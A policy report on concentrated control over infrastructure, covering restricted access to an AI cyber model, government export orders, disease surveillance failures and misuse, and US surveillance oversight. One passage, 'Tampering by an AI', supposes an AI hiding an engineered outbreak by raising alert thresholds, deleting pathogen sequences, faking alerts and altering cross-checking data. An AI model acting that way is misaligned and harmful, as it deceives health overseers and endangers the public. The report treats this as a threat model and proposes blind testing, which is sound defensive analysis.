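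These shares are a poor guide to how much would stop working if one vendor failed. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 crashed 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but Microsoft said the effects were broad because CrowdStrike's customers run many critical services. To assess the risk, a regulator would have to find out which hospitals and airlines depend on each vendor and whether they could operate without it.

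AI adds another layer of shared suppliers. *The Invisible Backbone*, a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that only a handful of companies build the large AI models on which other industries depend, so a vulnerability in one model can spread to the software built on it. Two security vendors that look independent may use the same model to sort their alerts, which would repeat the monoculture problem among the underlying AI models.

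### AI developers choose the defenders

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release, but defenders had much to gain from it. Nguyen's *Scaling Intelligence* reports that Mythos found 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in a single evaluation, work that would have taken elite human researchers years.

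Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations through Project Glasswing, whose launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and CrowdStrike (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*). Over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. It chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, in most cases affecting more than 100 million people (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

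Anthropic restricts access to Mythos because the model can also help an attacker exploit a flaw. It expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months and wanted to give defenders a head start. Starting with widely used software makes sense because a correction to Firefox protects everyone who installs it, including people without access to Mythos. This approach does much less for a hospital with an old booking system that nobody else uses. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but at that point it had chosen about 200.

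Access has widened since. In August, Anthropic began offering Mythos 5, the successor model, through products that return a defined result, such as a list of flaws with suggested fixes, and don't let customers give the model other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access. Any company with an enterprise subscription could now scan its own code. In October, Anthropic set up three levels of access for security professionals who pass its checks, while its public models continued to block most cybersecurity work (Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026)). Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced on November 30 that approved security teams in the American public sector can now use Mythos 5.2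 through Amazon's government cloud.

Governments elsewhere have had to negotiate for access. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited five months for Mythos 5, according to the French news site BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It is also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so it does not depend on one developer. The European Commission confirmed the agency's access to Mythos in September, according to The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026). That month, Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had not let Britain's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, although similar American bodies had tested it. The institute had tested Anthropic's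 earlier models before release.

Anthropic, a private company, decides which countries' defenders get its strongest tool and how soon, using criteria it sets itself. Some restriction is clearly justified, and nothing in this record suggests that Anthropic has used its position to coerce anyone. But its early choices favored companies that were already large. A security vendor with months of early access can improve its products before its competitors do, which could further concentrate the market.

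### Who can order the companies to act

The US government can take such a tool away within hours. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, which has cybersecurity restrictions. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

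The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration, which found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Officials may have had evidence they did not share, but outsiders could not judge because the government had not published the order or its reasons.

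Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department regularly sends private letters of this kind to chip exporters but had never issued one so broad. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department had long held that using software over the cloud is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

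On June 26 the Commerce Department exempted certain "trusted partners" from its license requirement, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Another AI developer released its new models that day to a small group whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request. The department withdrew the license requirement on June 30, after 18 days (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

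Keeping a tool for attackers away from hostile governments is a legitimate aim, so the order was not obviously misuse. But foreign defenders who relied on Mythos 5 lost access to it because a government they had not elected sent a letter they could not read. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

Governments can also stop a vendor's updates. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian security company Kaspersky from selling or updating its antivirus software in the United States. Shortly before the deadline that September, many American customers found that Kaspersky's program had removed itself and installed another company's product, UltraAV. The replacement was apparently harmless, but it shows what a vendor can do with the access it already has to customers' computers.

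It is less clear whether the American government can force a vendor to send out a harmful update. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would weaken the protections on a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after someone else unlocked the phone, so no higher court settled the question.

Most of the bodies that oversee cloud and security companies have limited powers. The US Cyber Safety Review Board could only make recommendations, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. European financial supervisors have more authority. In November 2025 they designated 19 technology suppliers as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The designation lets them inspect these suppliers and fine those that don't cooperate. But it covers only services to banks and other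 financial firms, so it doesn't extend to a hospital's security software.

Customers can refuse an update if the vendor lets them, as CrowdStrike now does. Waiting a day would have spared a customer the July 2024 crash, but it would also have left a Ukrainian ministry without the protection Microsoft prepared in three hours on the eve of the invasion.

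## National disease surveillance and how it has failed or been misused

A national health agency's power comes mainly from information, since it usually can't shut anything off as a grid operator or security vendor can. It collects reports from laboratories, hospitals and sewage plants, interprets them and decides when to tell the public. Most of its failures are therefore late, missing or false alerts. Governments also use some surveillance systems to control where individuals may go, and in 2022 Chinese officials used one to stop a protest.

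Audits and news reports document actual failures in these systems. They are weaker evidence of how well the systems detect attacks and outbreaks, because no known attack has tested the American system built to detect biological attacks, and nobody can count the outbreaks that every system missed.

### From a sample to a decision

In the United States, most surveillance begins in the states. Laboratories report confirmed cases of certain diseases to the state health department, which passes them on to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to CDC's *National Wastewater Data for Respiratory Viruses* (2026), sewage can reveal an outbreak before sick people go to a doctor, as well as infections without symptoms. Workers at a treatment plant take a sample, and a laboratory measures how much genetic material it contains from particular viruses. The laboratory may also read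 the material's genetic code to learn which variant is spreading. CDC combines the results and publishes national figures every Friday. State and local officials then decide whether to warn hospitals or offer vaccinations.

CDC's *Using the Wastewater Viral Activity Level* explains how CDC turns wastewater readings into labels. For each site, CDC sets a baseline at the 10th percentile of two years of readings. It then measures how far the current reading is above that baseline, adjusting for how much the site's readings usually vary, and assigns one of five labels from "very low" to "very high". The national figure is the median of the state and territory figures. CDC reviews the method every summer and applies any changes to past data too.

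One organization can suppress, delay or invent an alert at each of these steps:

| Step | Who controls it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Plant staff, local technicians or a contractor | They skip a sample, or someone contaminates it |
| Testing | A state, university or company laboratory | It reports a false result or doesn't look for the pathogen |
| National analysis | CDC | It changes a baseline or threshold for every site at once |
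| Publication | CDC and the department above it | Officials hold back or delay the results |
| Action | State and local officials | They ignore a true alert or act on a false one |

A dishonest laboratory can invent or hide an outbreak in the area it serves, but only CDC can change the national picture. Outsiders can check that picture against state dashboards, hospital records and independent networks.

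### BioWatch

The United States deployed BioWatch in 2003 to detect airborne biological attacks, after mailed anthrax spores killed five people. About 600 samplers in more than 30 cities draw air through filters, according to Government Executive's *The Government’s Bioterror-Response Website May Be Leaking Sensitive Data* (2018). Once a day, a technician takes each filter to a public health laboratory, which tests it for DNA from anthrax and a few other pathogens, according to Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015). If there is a match, local and federal officials urgently discuss whether an attack has taken place.

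The BioWatch process can take up to 36 hours, according to an Alabama Public Radio (2015) story on a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. That delay is serious for anthrax because treatment works best before symptoms appear. The Department of Homeland Security, which ran BioWatch, proposed an automated version that would take six hours, but technicians were still collecting filters by hand in 2021.

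GAO counted 149 false positives between 2003 and 2014. If 600 samplers each produced one filter a day, that is about one for every 18,000 filters, which is a low rate. But biological attacks are so rare that, as far as anyone knows, every alarm in those 12 years was false, and there was about one a month. People who have seen only false alarms have good reason to hesitate over a real one. After an alarm in Denver in 2008, officials considered moving or delaying a speech by Barack Obama and took six hours to decide that the alarm was false, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The biodefender that cries wolf* (2012).

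Homeland Security argued that these alarms were not false positives because the samplers had detected real, though harmless, organisms. The Los Angeles Times (2012) reported that a National Academy of Sciences panel rejected this argument. The panel's definition of a false positive is more useful to a mayor deciding whether to evacuate a stadium.

Nobody knows how often BioWatch would miss an attack. GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had not set the performance requirements needed to test this. *Biological Threat Detection and Response Challenges Remain for BioWatch* (2021), an audit by the DHS inspector general, found samplers in only 22 of the 50 states and tests for only 6 of 14 known threats. DHS had not reconsidered where to put the samplers since 2003.

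The auditors also found that 34 of the 35 areas with samplers had missed daily samples in 2018 and 2019. Power losses, including unplugged samplers, caused 906 of the gaps, and vandalism, tampering or theft caused 13. These were well under 1 percent of all samples, but an attacker would only have to disable the samplers near the target. In three states, 6 of 17 locations had no locks or barriers. Homeland Security said it could not force local partners to secure the equipment because its agreements with them did not require it.

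A contractor also kept the program's data on an insecure website for over a decade, according to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation summarized in SecurityInfoWatch's *Sensitive data from DHS bioterror defense program was easily accessible online*. The site held test results, response plans, the locations of at least some samplers and a list of the pathogens BioWatch could detect. An attacker could have used this information to choose a pathogen and a place that the system did not cover. The department shut the site down in May 2019 and moved the data behind a federal firewall. *DHS Stored Bioterrorism Data On Unsecured Servers* (Handelman, 2019) quotes a passage in which officials acknowledged that they did not know whether hackers had ever got in.

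Some public health officials defended BioWatch in 2012, telling CIDRAP News that it was far from perfect but too early to scrap (*Public health officials respond to critique of BioWatch*). A former head of the office that ran it later wrote in The Hill that in Seattle, BioWatch committees were the only place where public health and public safety leaders met regularly, and that this group was the first to detect Covid-19 in the United States. If so, the benefit came from the meetings, which a city could hold without any samplers.

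Homeland Security has also worked on a replacement with faster sensors, but GAO's *Biodefense* warns that pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can give off signals like those of a biological weapon. In 2026 Congress dissolved the office responsible for BioWatch and spread its work across the department. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, expects that work to have much less influence as a result.

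### Sewage and sequencing

CDC's National Wastewater Surveillance System, which began in September 2020, depends much more on local organizations. By June 2026 it had about 1,300 sites serving 144 million people, according to The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026). States run most of the testing and decide how much to do. This local control has also left large gaps in coverage. California had 80 sites reporting to CDC, while Louisiana and Mississippi had fewer than five.

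The network has detected outbreaks before clinics did. When a new Covid variant, BA.3.2, appeared in late 2025, researchers detected it in sewage in about 20 states before anyone found it in a patient, according to Marc Johnson, a virologist at the University of Missouri.

Most of the money for this local testing is federal. The government put more than $500 million of Covid relief into the system between 2021 and 2024, according to Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up*, but Congress has never given it a permanent budget. Most of the state agencies that answered The Sick Times' questions said all their funding came from CDC grants. Several, including Colorado's and Ohio's, have enough to continue into at least 2027, so the network would shrink gradually if federal support ended.

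CDC also pays one company, Verily, to run wastewater testing where state programs are weak. Verily's contract was due to end in mid-September 2026, and it won the next one on September 28. CDC warned of a brief gap in data from about 200 sites while testing restarted. The best-known independent check on CDC's figures, the WastewaterSCAN network led by Stanford and Emory universities, has also used Verily for laboratory work.

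Most of this testing looks for viruses chosen in advance and would miss an unfamiliar one. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample and compares it with databases of known organisms, so it can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. It is expensive because a virus that has infected few people makes up a tiny fraction of the material in sewage. Such monitoring is still small in the United States, where the nonprofit SecureBio works with university laboratories to sequence sewage this way. Britain's health security agency is building a system around metagenomic tests of hospital patients.

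CDC's pathogen sequencing program, Advanced Molecular Detection, received $43 million in 2026. According to CDC's 2027 budget table, the president wants to raise this to $66 million but cut the main preparedness grant to states from $735 million to $350 million. The table has no separate line for wastewater. Better central sequencing would be of limited use if the states collected fewer samples.

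### Who decides what counts as "high"

In late September 2026, CDC rated the level of coronavirus in American sewage "low" while WastewaterSCAN rated it "high" (Ladyzhets, *National COVID-19 trends, September 29*, 2026). The two networks had already disagreed before CDC changed its thresholds on August 14, when CDC's label was "very low" and WastewaterSCAN's was "high" (The Sick Times, *National COVID-19 trends, August 11*, 2026). The disagreement alone therefore doesn't show that officials used the new thresholds to make the problem look smaller. The networks use different methods, and because CDC compares each site only with its own past two years, a virus that has been common throughout that time can look normal.

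In *Covid-19 wastewater levels ain't what they used to be*, the physician Jeremy Faust (2026) points out that CDC's new thresholds for Covid-19 in wastewater moved in both directions. Some readings that CDC would once have called "high" are now "moderate", but "very high" is now easier to reach. Faust also found that wastewater levels really had fallen over several years, along with hospital admissions. Still, he warned that outsiders can't always tell whether a change comes from career scientists or political appointees.

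A similar dispute had arisen a year earlier. According to The Sick Times' *National COVID-19 trends, August 19* (2025), CDC had just raised its thresholds when it reported that its national measure had risen 55 percent in one week, and it called the level "low". Neither episode is good evidence of political interference, and CDC publishes its method and data for others to check. But an agency that wanted to play down an outbreak could do so by raising its thresholds, without falsifying any measurements.

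### Interruptions in 2025

On January 21, 2025, the day after Donald Trump returned to office, the Department of Health and Human Services told its agencies to stop most public communications until a presidential appointee had reviewed them. CDC's *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*, in which the agency tells doctors about outbreaks, missed two issues, its first gap in more than 60 years. One study, not published until February, had found signs of recent bird flu infection in 3 of 150 cattle veterinarians, including one who did not work in any state with known infections in cattle. A single department could stop completed laboratory results from reaching doctors.

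Later that year CDC required FoodNet, its program for actively tracking food poisoning, to monitor only two pathogens instead of eight. One of the six it dropped causes cyclosporiasis, an intestinal disease. In July 2026 Senator Jon Ossoff attacked the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., over the decision (Carter, 2026, *Jon Ossoff rips RFK Jr. for scaling back of cyclosporiasis tracking program*). This kind of failure is harder to notice than a missing report, because cases that nobody looks for don't appear in the figures.

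A budget dispute then shut down much of the federal government from October 1 to November 12, 2025. CDC stopped updating most of its public data on flu, Covid-19 and other respiratory viruses as winter approached. During the shutdown, the administration also sent dismissal notices to about 1,300 CDC employees, then withdrew roughly 700, saying it had made a mistake. States and WastewaterSCAN kept publishing data, so people could often follow local conditions, but they had no current official national summary.

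Groups of states had already begun organizing their own health advice, mainly because Kennedy had changed federal vaccine policy. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed the West Coast Health Alliance in September 2025, and northeastern states announced a similar group that month. In October, 15 Democratic governors created a national alliance that also plans to share data and prepare for emergencies. These alliances give their members a second source of advice if CDC is silent or wrong. But they can't require other states to report to them, and their members still depend on federal grants. States and localities have lost an estimated $11.4 billion in pandemic response funds since January 2025 (Abramsky, 2026, *Experts Sound the Alarm*).

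Around December 1, 2026, days after the United States lost its measles elimination status, members of Congress from both parties backed a bill to strengthen wastewater monitoring, according to The Sumter Item's *U.S. measles outbreak prompts bipartisan call for more wastewater testing* (2026).

### Red codes in Henan

China's Covid health codes both tracked residents and restricted their movement. Residents scanned a code at each public place they visited, and a phone app showed their supposed level of risk. People with a red code could not enter public places or use public transport (Fortune, 2022).

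In April 2022 four banks in Henan province froze online withdrawals. Depositors traveled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their savings. In June many found that their health codes had turned red, though the city had no Covid risk areas at the time. A district health office said this had happened only to people who had not reported their arrival three days in advance. Depositors told Sixth Tone they did not accept this explanation. It also could not account for the red codes of people who had never come to Zhengzhou.

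The depositors complained online and to journalists, and the city's discipline inspectors opened an investigation, according to China Daily's *Depositors seeing red in Henan as probe made into possible bank fraud*. Five days later the inspectors announced that 1,317 depositors had received red codes, only 446 of whom were in Zhengzhou. Two senior officials in the city's Covid command, Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, had decided to assign the codes and three others had carried out the decision, according to Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama*. This was misuse by the system's owner, because both men were lawfully in charge of the city's epidemic controls.

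The authorities disciplined all five officials. The following month, Sixth Tone reported that red codes were still appearing on depositors' phones, so the punishments had evidently not removed the ability to turn someone's code red for reasons unrelated to health.

This misuse was unusually easy to expose. A red code is obvious to the person who gets it, and more than a thousand people with the same grievance could compare theirs. If officials had instead used the scans to find out where a few journalists had been, the journalists would have seen no change on their phones. The count of 1,317 comes from the authorities and covers only one dispute, so it can't show how often officials elsewhere misused the codes.

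### What sewage reveals about people

Officials could not have used sewage data to stop the depositors. A sample from a treatment plant typically mixes the waste of thousands of people, so officials can't use a high reading to decide whom to turn away at a railway station. BioWatch's air filters have the same advantage. This protection doesn't depend on officials obeying a rule against misuse, because the samples lack the information needed to single someone out. Systems that follow a person's movements, including some phone-based contact tracing, do not have this protection.

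Sewage sampling is less anonymous when it covers fewer people or when officials can combine it with other records. Samples from one apartment building's drain could point to a particular family. Researchers in Cook County, Illinois, linked a measles sequence in sewage to a single patient. Sewage also contains human DNA, which metagenomic sequencing can pick up unless the laboratory filters it out.

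Sewage testing can also miss cases that a clinic would find. In Wisconsin in February 2026, it detected only one of two unrelated measles cases, according to *Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance* (Shafer, 2026). Two cases are too few to establish a detection rate, but health departments still need doctors' reports, which identify patients as sewage testing does not.

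### Tampering by an AI

Nobody has publicly documented an AI tampering with a national disease surveillance system, but people have already done much of what such an AI would need to do. Officials in Zhengzhou changed health codes for political reasons, and BioWatch's list of detectable pathogens was on an insecure website for years. An AI agent with the right accounts would have the same access.

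No one knows whether an AI would try this or whether anyone would notice. An attacker that planned to infect people secretly, like the AI in *AI 2027*, would want to hide the early infections, and could do so most easily in the central system. It might raise an alert threshold, or delete a sequence from the database that software uses to recognize pathogens. Hospitals would still fill with patients if the disease made people ill quickly, so the deception would work best if the disease had few early symptoms. The attacker would also have to alter the states' data and WastewaterSCAN's, or outsiders might notice the discrepancy.

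An AI could also fake outbreaks. Repeated false alerts would waste officials' time and might lead them to ignore a real one. This danger is familiar from BioWatch. Similar tampering could affect the screening of DNA orders, which is meant to stop people from obtaining the material for a dangerous pathogen.

Health agencies could test part of this risk now by adding a harmless, known sequence to a few samples without telling the laboratories or analysts, then checking whether the expected alert appears.

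## How cyber sensors and bulk collection have been extended and overseen

A network sensor searches for whatever patterns its operators give it, whether a malware signature or someone's email address. Whether a government uses its sensors only for defense therefore depends largely on laws and the people who enforce them. Audits, court rulings and leaked documents show how the United States extended one surveillance program from terrorists to hackers, and how much of this overseers could see or stop.

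### How EINSTEIN inspects traffic

EINSTEIN is a system for detecting attacks on the networks of American civilian agencies. The Department of Homeland Security built it in stages, starting in 2003. EINSTEIN 1 records which addresses exchange traffic, when, and how much. EINSTEIN 2 compares the traffic with signatures (known patterns of malicious data) and alerts analysts to any matches. EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated, which internet providers operate for the agencies, can block malicious emails and connections to hostile domains. By early 2016 the department was sending signatures to 228 sensors on government networks, according to Security Affairs.

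That January, *Information Security* (2016), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, described EINSTEIN's ability to detect intrusions as limited. The auditors compared its signatures with 489 known vulnerabilities in Adobe Acrobat, Flash, Internet Explorer, Java and Microsoft Office. The signatures covered 29 of them, or 6 percent, some only partly, according to Defense One's *US Homeland Security's $6B Firewall* (2016). One reason was that the department had not connected EINSTEIN to the national database of security flaws. EINSTEIN also did not look for departures from normal network behavior, so it would miss an attack for which nobody had written a signature.

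The 6 percent figure measures coverage of known flaws in five programs, not the share of attacks that EINSTEIN caught. Attackers use some flaws far more than others, and agencies had other defenses. Still, the audit gives reason to doubt that a central system always has better information than its members, because much of what EINSTEIN lacked was public. EINSTEIN also missed the later SolarWinds attack, because no signature for the hackers' code existed yet.

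CISA, which now runs EINSTEIN, has since replaced parts of it. Protective DNS took over blocking hostile domains, and in 2024 CISA began moving the analysis of sensor data to a new platform, the Cyber Analytics and Data System. GAO's 2017 follow-up audit, also titled *Information Security*, describes a companion program that gives agencies tools for finding and fixing their own weaknesses. CISA later used that program to put monitoring software on agencies' computers.

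That software can catch attacks that match no signature and read data that encryption hides from a network sensor, so it is probably a better detector. Nobody appears to have published a test comparable to the 2016 audit, though. The software would also reveal more to anyone who took control of it or misused it.

### From terrorists to hackers

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, grew out of surveillance that President George W. Bush secretly ordered after the September 11, 2001, attacks. It lets intelligence agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a separate court order for each person. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit rules for choosing targets and handling data, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews them every year.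 Analysts then choose "selectors", such as a target's email address or phone number, and the companies must help the government collect the messages.

The agencies had about 349,823 targets in 2025, according to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency. When a target writes to an American, the agencies get that message too.

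In mid-2012, Justice Department lawyers wrote two secret memos allowing the NSA to search internet cables on American soil, without a warrant, for data linked to computer intrusions. *New Snowden Documents Reveal Secret Memos Expanding Spying* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2015) made this public in June 2015, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The Justice Department let the NSA search only for addresses and "cybersignatures", patterns associated with hacking, that it could tie to foreign governments, and the agency sought permission to go further. EINSTEIN does something similar, but on the government's own traffic rather than the public's.

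Searching for hackers also brings in their victims' data. If a hacker steals a company's records and sends them abroad, a surveillance system that uses a signature to detect the theft may also copy the records. The New York Times' *Hunting for Hackers, N.S.A. Secretly Expands Internet Spying at U.S. Border* (2015) quotes an internal NSA document as saying that hacker signatures "pull in a lot". Brian Hale, a spokesman for the director of national intelligence, replied that no one should be surprised that the government gathers intelligence on foreign powers that attack American networks.

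Hale had a point, because foreign hackers are a reasonable intelligence target and the 2008 law was never limited to terrorism. But the government extended the program without public notice or debate, so citizens could not object or ask for limits on what happened to victims' data. The emptywheel post *Section 702 Used for Cybersecurity* goes further and accuses PCLOB of hiding this use of the program in its 2014 report.

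PCLOB's staff now openly acknowledge that hackers may fall under any of the program's four approved subjects: foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and drug trafficking. Because cyber defense is not a separate subject, the list doesn't show how much of the collection concerns cyber defense.

The program has also narrowed in one respect. In 2017 the government stopped collecting messages that mentioned a target but were neither to nor from that person, and Congress prohibited the practice in 2024. The same law also extended the program, though by an open vote. It added drug trafficking, widened the range of companies that must help, and provided for checks on foreigners applying to travel to the United States.

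### Searches for Americans' messages

Analysts can search the collected messages for a particular American without a warrant, even though Section 702 does not allow the government to target Americans. FBI agents have often broken the rules for these searches. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from a group that wants a warrant requirement, lists baseless searches for protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. These abuses occurred even though the FBI can search data from only about 3 percent of the program's targets.

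The official count of FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to the government's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026). The FBI declined to explain the increase to The Record. Since 2024, the law has required agents to record a reason for each search and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and the Justice Department must audit every search. From April to November 2024, 98.5 percent of the FBI's searches complied with the rules.

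However, the 2024 count and compliance rate are both incomplete. That August, Justice Department officials learned about an FBI tool that let agents filter the data. Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) explains that an agent could choose a case file, phone number or account from a menu and review the communications of people in contact with foreign targets. The department decided that this amounted to searching the raw data, and the FBI switched the tool off in early 2025. The Brennan Center points out that nobody had counted or audited these searches, and that agents had not obtained the required approvals.

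PCLOB's staff thought the added privacy risk was probably minimal, because the filtered results would nearly always have overlapped with those of the broader search the agent had already run. That is a fair point about what agents could see, but the approval rule is meant to control finding one American among a foreign target's many contacts, and a filter makes that much easier.

The surveillance court objected to filter tools again on March 17, 2026, when it renewed the program for a year. The opinion is classified, so the public knows about it only from press reports (The American Prospect, 2026). According to those reports, the FBI had been using another such tool, and the NSA and CIA had similar ones. If so, the 2025 count is incomplete too, and we can infer little from the apparent increase from 2024.

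In 2025, the FBI made 839 searches for politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects, up from 227 the year before. The increase isn't necessarily a sign of abuse, since an agent may search for a politician's name to find out whether foreign hackers are targeting them.

Courts have not settled whether the Constitution requires a warrant for such searches. Three federal appeals courts have upheld the collection of Americans' messages with foreign targets. But in a decision made public in January 2025, a federal trial judge in New York ruled that the FBI should have had a warrant to search the collected messages for information about Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn man, though she let his conviction stand. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) examines the case.

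### Collection under an expired law

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, after attempts to extend it temporarily failed amid opposition from both parties, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). Collection continued because, as Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains, the law keeps existing court orders in force until they run out, and companies must still comply with them. The court's March order lasts until March 17, 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

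An expiry date is meant to make a government justify its powers before it can keep using them. This one forced a debate, but the program still ran for nine months without a law that Congress was willing to renew.

Democratic support for renewing Section 702 collapsed in the spring after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Some senior Democrats now want to renew the law before their party takes control of Congress in January. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, warned that a renewal next year would produce "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). One Republican senator proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defense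 bill. More than 25 civil society groups opposed that plan and asked for a warrant requirement.

The question was still open on December 4, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The article also points out that a warrant requirement would protect only Americans, and not, for example, a German or Japanese user of an American email service.

### The attacks it helped to stop

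The agencies have a substantial case for keeping the program. According to PCLOB, it helped them discover a planned attack, inspired by the Islamic State group, on a concert in Europe, and police arrested the plotters. In October 2023 it revealed a threat to American military bases abroad, which the FBI passed on immediately. It also revealed Chinese attempts to hack an American transportation hub, so the FBI could warn the network's operators. In the second half of the 2025 fiscal year, 95 percent of the FBI's technical reporting on cyber threats relied on Section 702.

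PCLOB's staff also defend searches for Americans. In 2023 the FBI stopped a potentially imminent attack by an American who had chosen infrastructure targets, less than a month after it first identified him and searched the data for him. Agents also search for possible victims of hacking. If the government is already collecting a foreign hacker's communications, searching them for a hospital's address may show that the hacker has broken in. A warrant based on suspicion of a crime would not suit such a search, because nobody suspects the hospital, but Congress could let agents search with the victim's consent. The staff worry that paperwork and fear of punishment now discourage useful searches.

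The agencies supplied these examples, and outsiders can't check them against the classified version of the report. The 95 percent figure measures how heavily the FBI uses the program, not how many threats the bureau would miss without it. Even so, the examples are specific and varied enough to make a good case for collecting foreigners' messages. They are weaker evidence against a warrant requirement, because most of them don't depend on searching for an American.

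### The European court's conditions

Britain's GCHQ also copied traffic from internet cables and searched it. After Snowden's disclosures, campaigners and journalists challenged this practice in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in May 2021. The judges accepted that governments may intercept communications in bulk to protect national security. But they held that the intrusion grows as officials move from copying traffic to searching it, reading the results and storing or sharing them, so safeguards must cover the whole process. National law must set out:

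- the grounds on which officials may authorize bulk interception;
- the circumstances in which they may intercept a person's communications;
- the procedure for authorization;
- how analysts select, examine and use the material;
- the precautions they must take when sharing it;
- how long they may intercept and store communications, and when they must delete them;
- how an independent authority supervises compliance, and its powers to deal with violations;
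- how an independent body reviews compliance afterwards, and its powers to deal with violations.

The British system had three main defects. A minister authorized the interception, rather than someone independent of the government. Warrant applications did not describe the categories of search terms. Analysts did not need prior internal approval to use search terms linked to an identifiable person. The court found that Britain had violated the right to privacy, and that it had also violated freedom of expression because it protected journalists' confidential material poorly.

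Britain had already replaced the law with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which requires a judicial commissioner to approve such warrants. One judge, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, thought the ruling was far too permissive. The eight conditions regulate procedure more than scale, so a government could meet all of them and still collect enormous amounts of data. But they cover the right stages. The FBI's filter tool, for example, concerned how agents examined messages the government already had, which a rule about collection alone would not cover.

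### Japan's active cyber defense law

Japan passed a law in May 2025 that lets the government analyze internet traffic entering, leaving or passing through the country for signs of cyberattacks. The law also allows the police and the armed forces to break into servers that attackers are using and disable them. The government is introducing these powers in stages and plans to have the whole system working in 2027.

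Because Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications, the law excludes traffic between two points inside the country. Before officials examine any data, software must select technical information, such as network addresses and commands, and discard the content of messages. Officials can't misuse that content because they never receive it. But this protection depends on nobody changing the software, so an overseer would need people who can inspect the code.

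The law creates an independent commission with a chair and four other members, whom the prime minister appoints with parliament's consent. The commission must approve the collection of traffic in advance, unless the communications company's customer has agreed to it. It must normally approve operations against servers too, but in an emergency, officials may act first and notify it afterwards. Since cyberattacks can unfold in minutes, officials could end up using that exception routinely. The commission is too new to have much of a record. The number of emergency notifications will be an important early sign of whether it has real control.

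### What overseers can see and stop

The American surveillance court can end, change or limit surveillance, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). The chief justice selects its judges from among federal judges, and the president cannot dismiss them. But the court learns about violations mainly from the government. It could not object to the FBI's first filter tool until the Justice Department had noticed and reported it.

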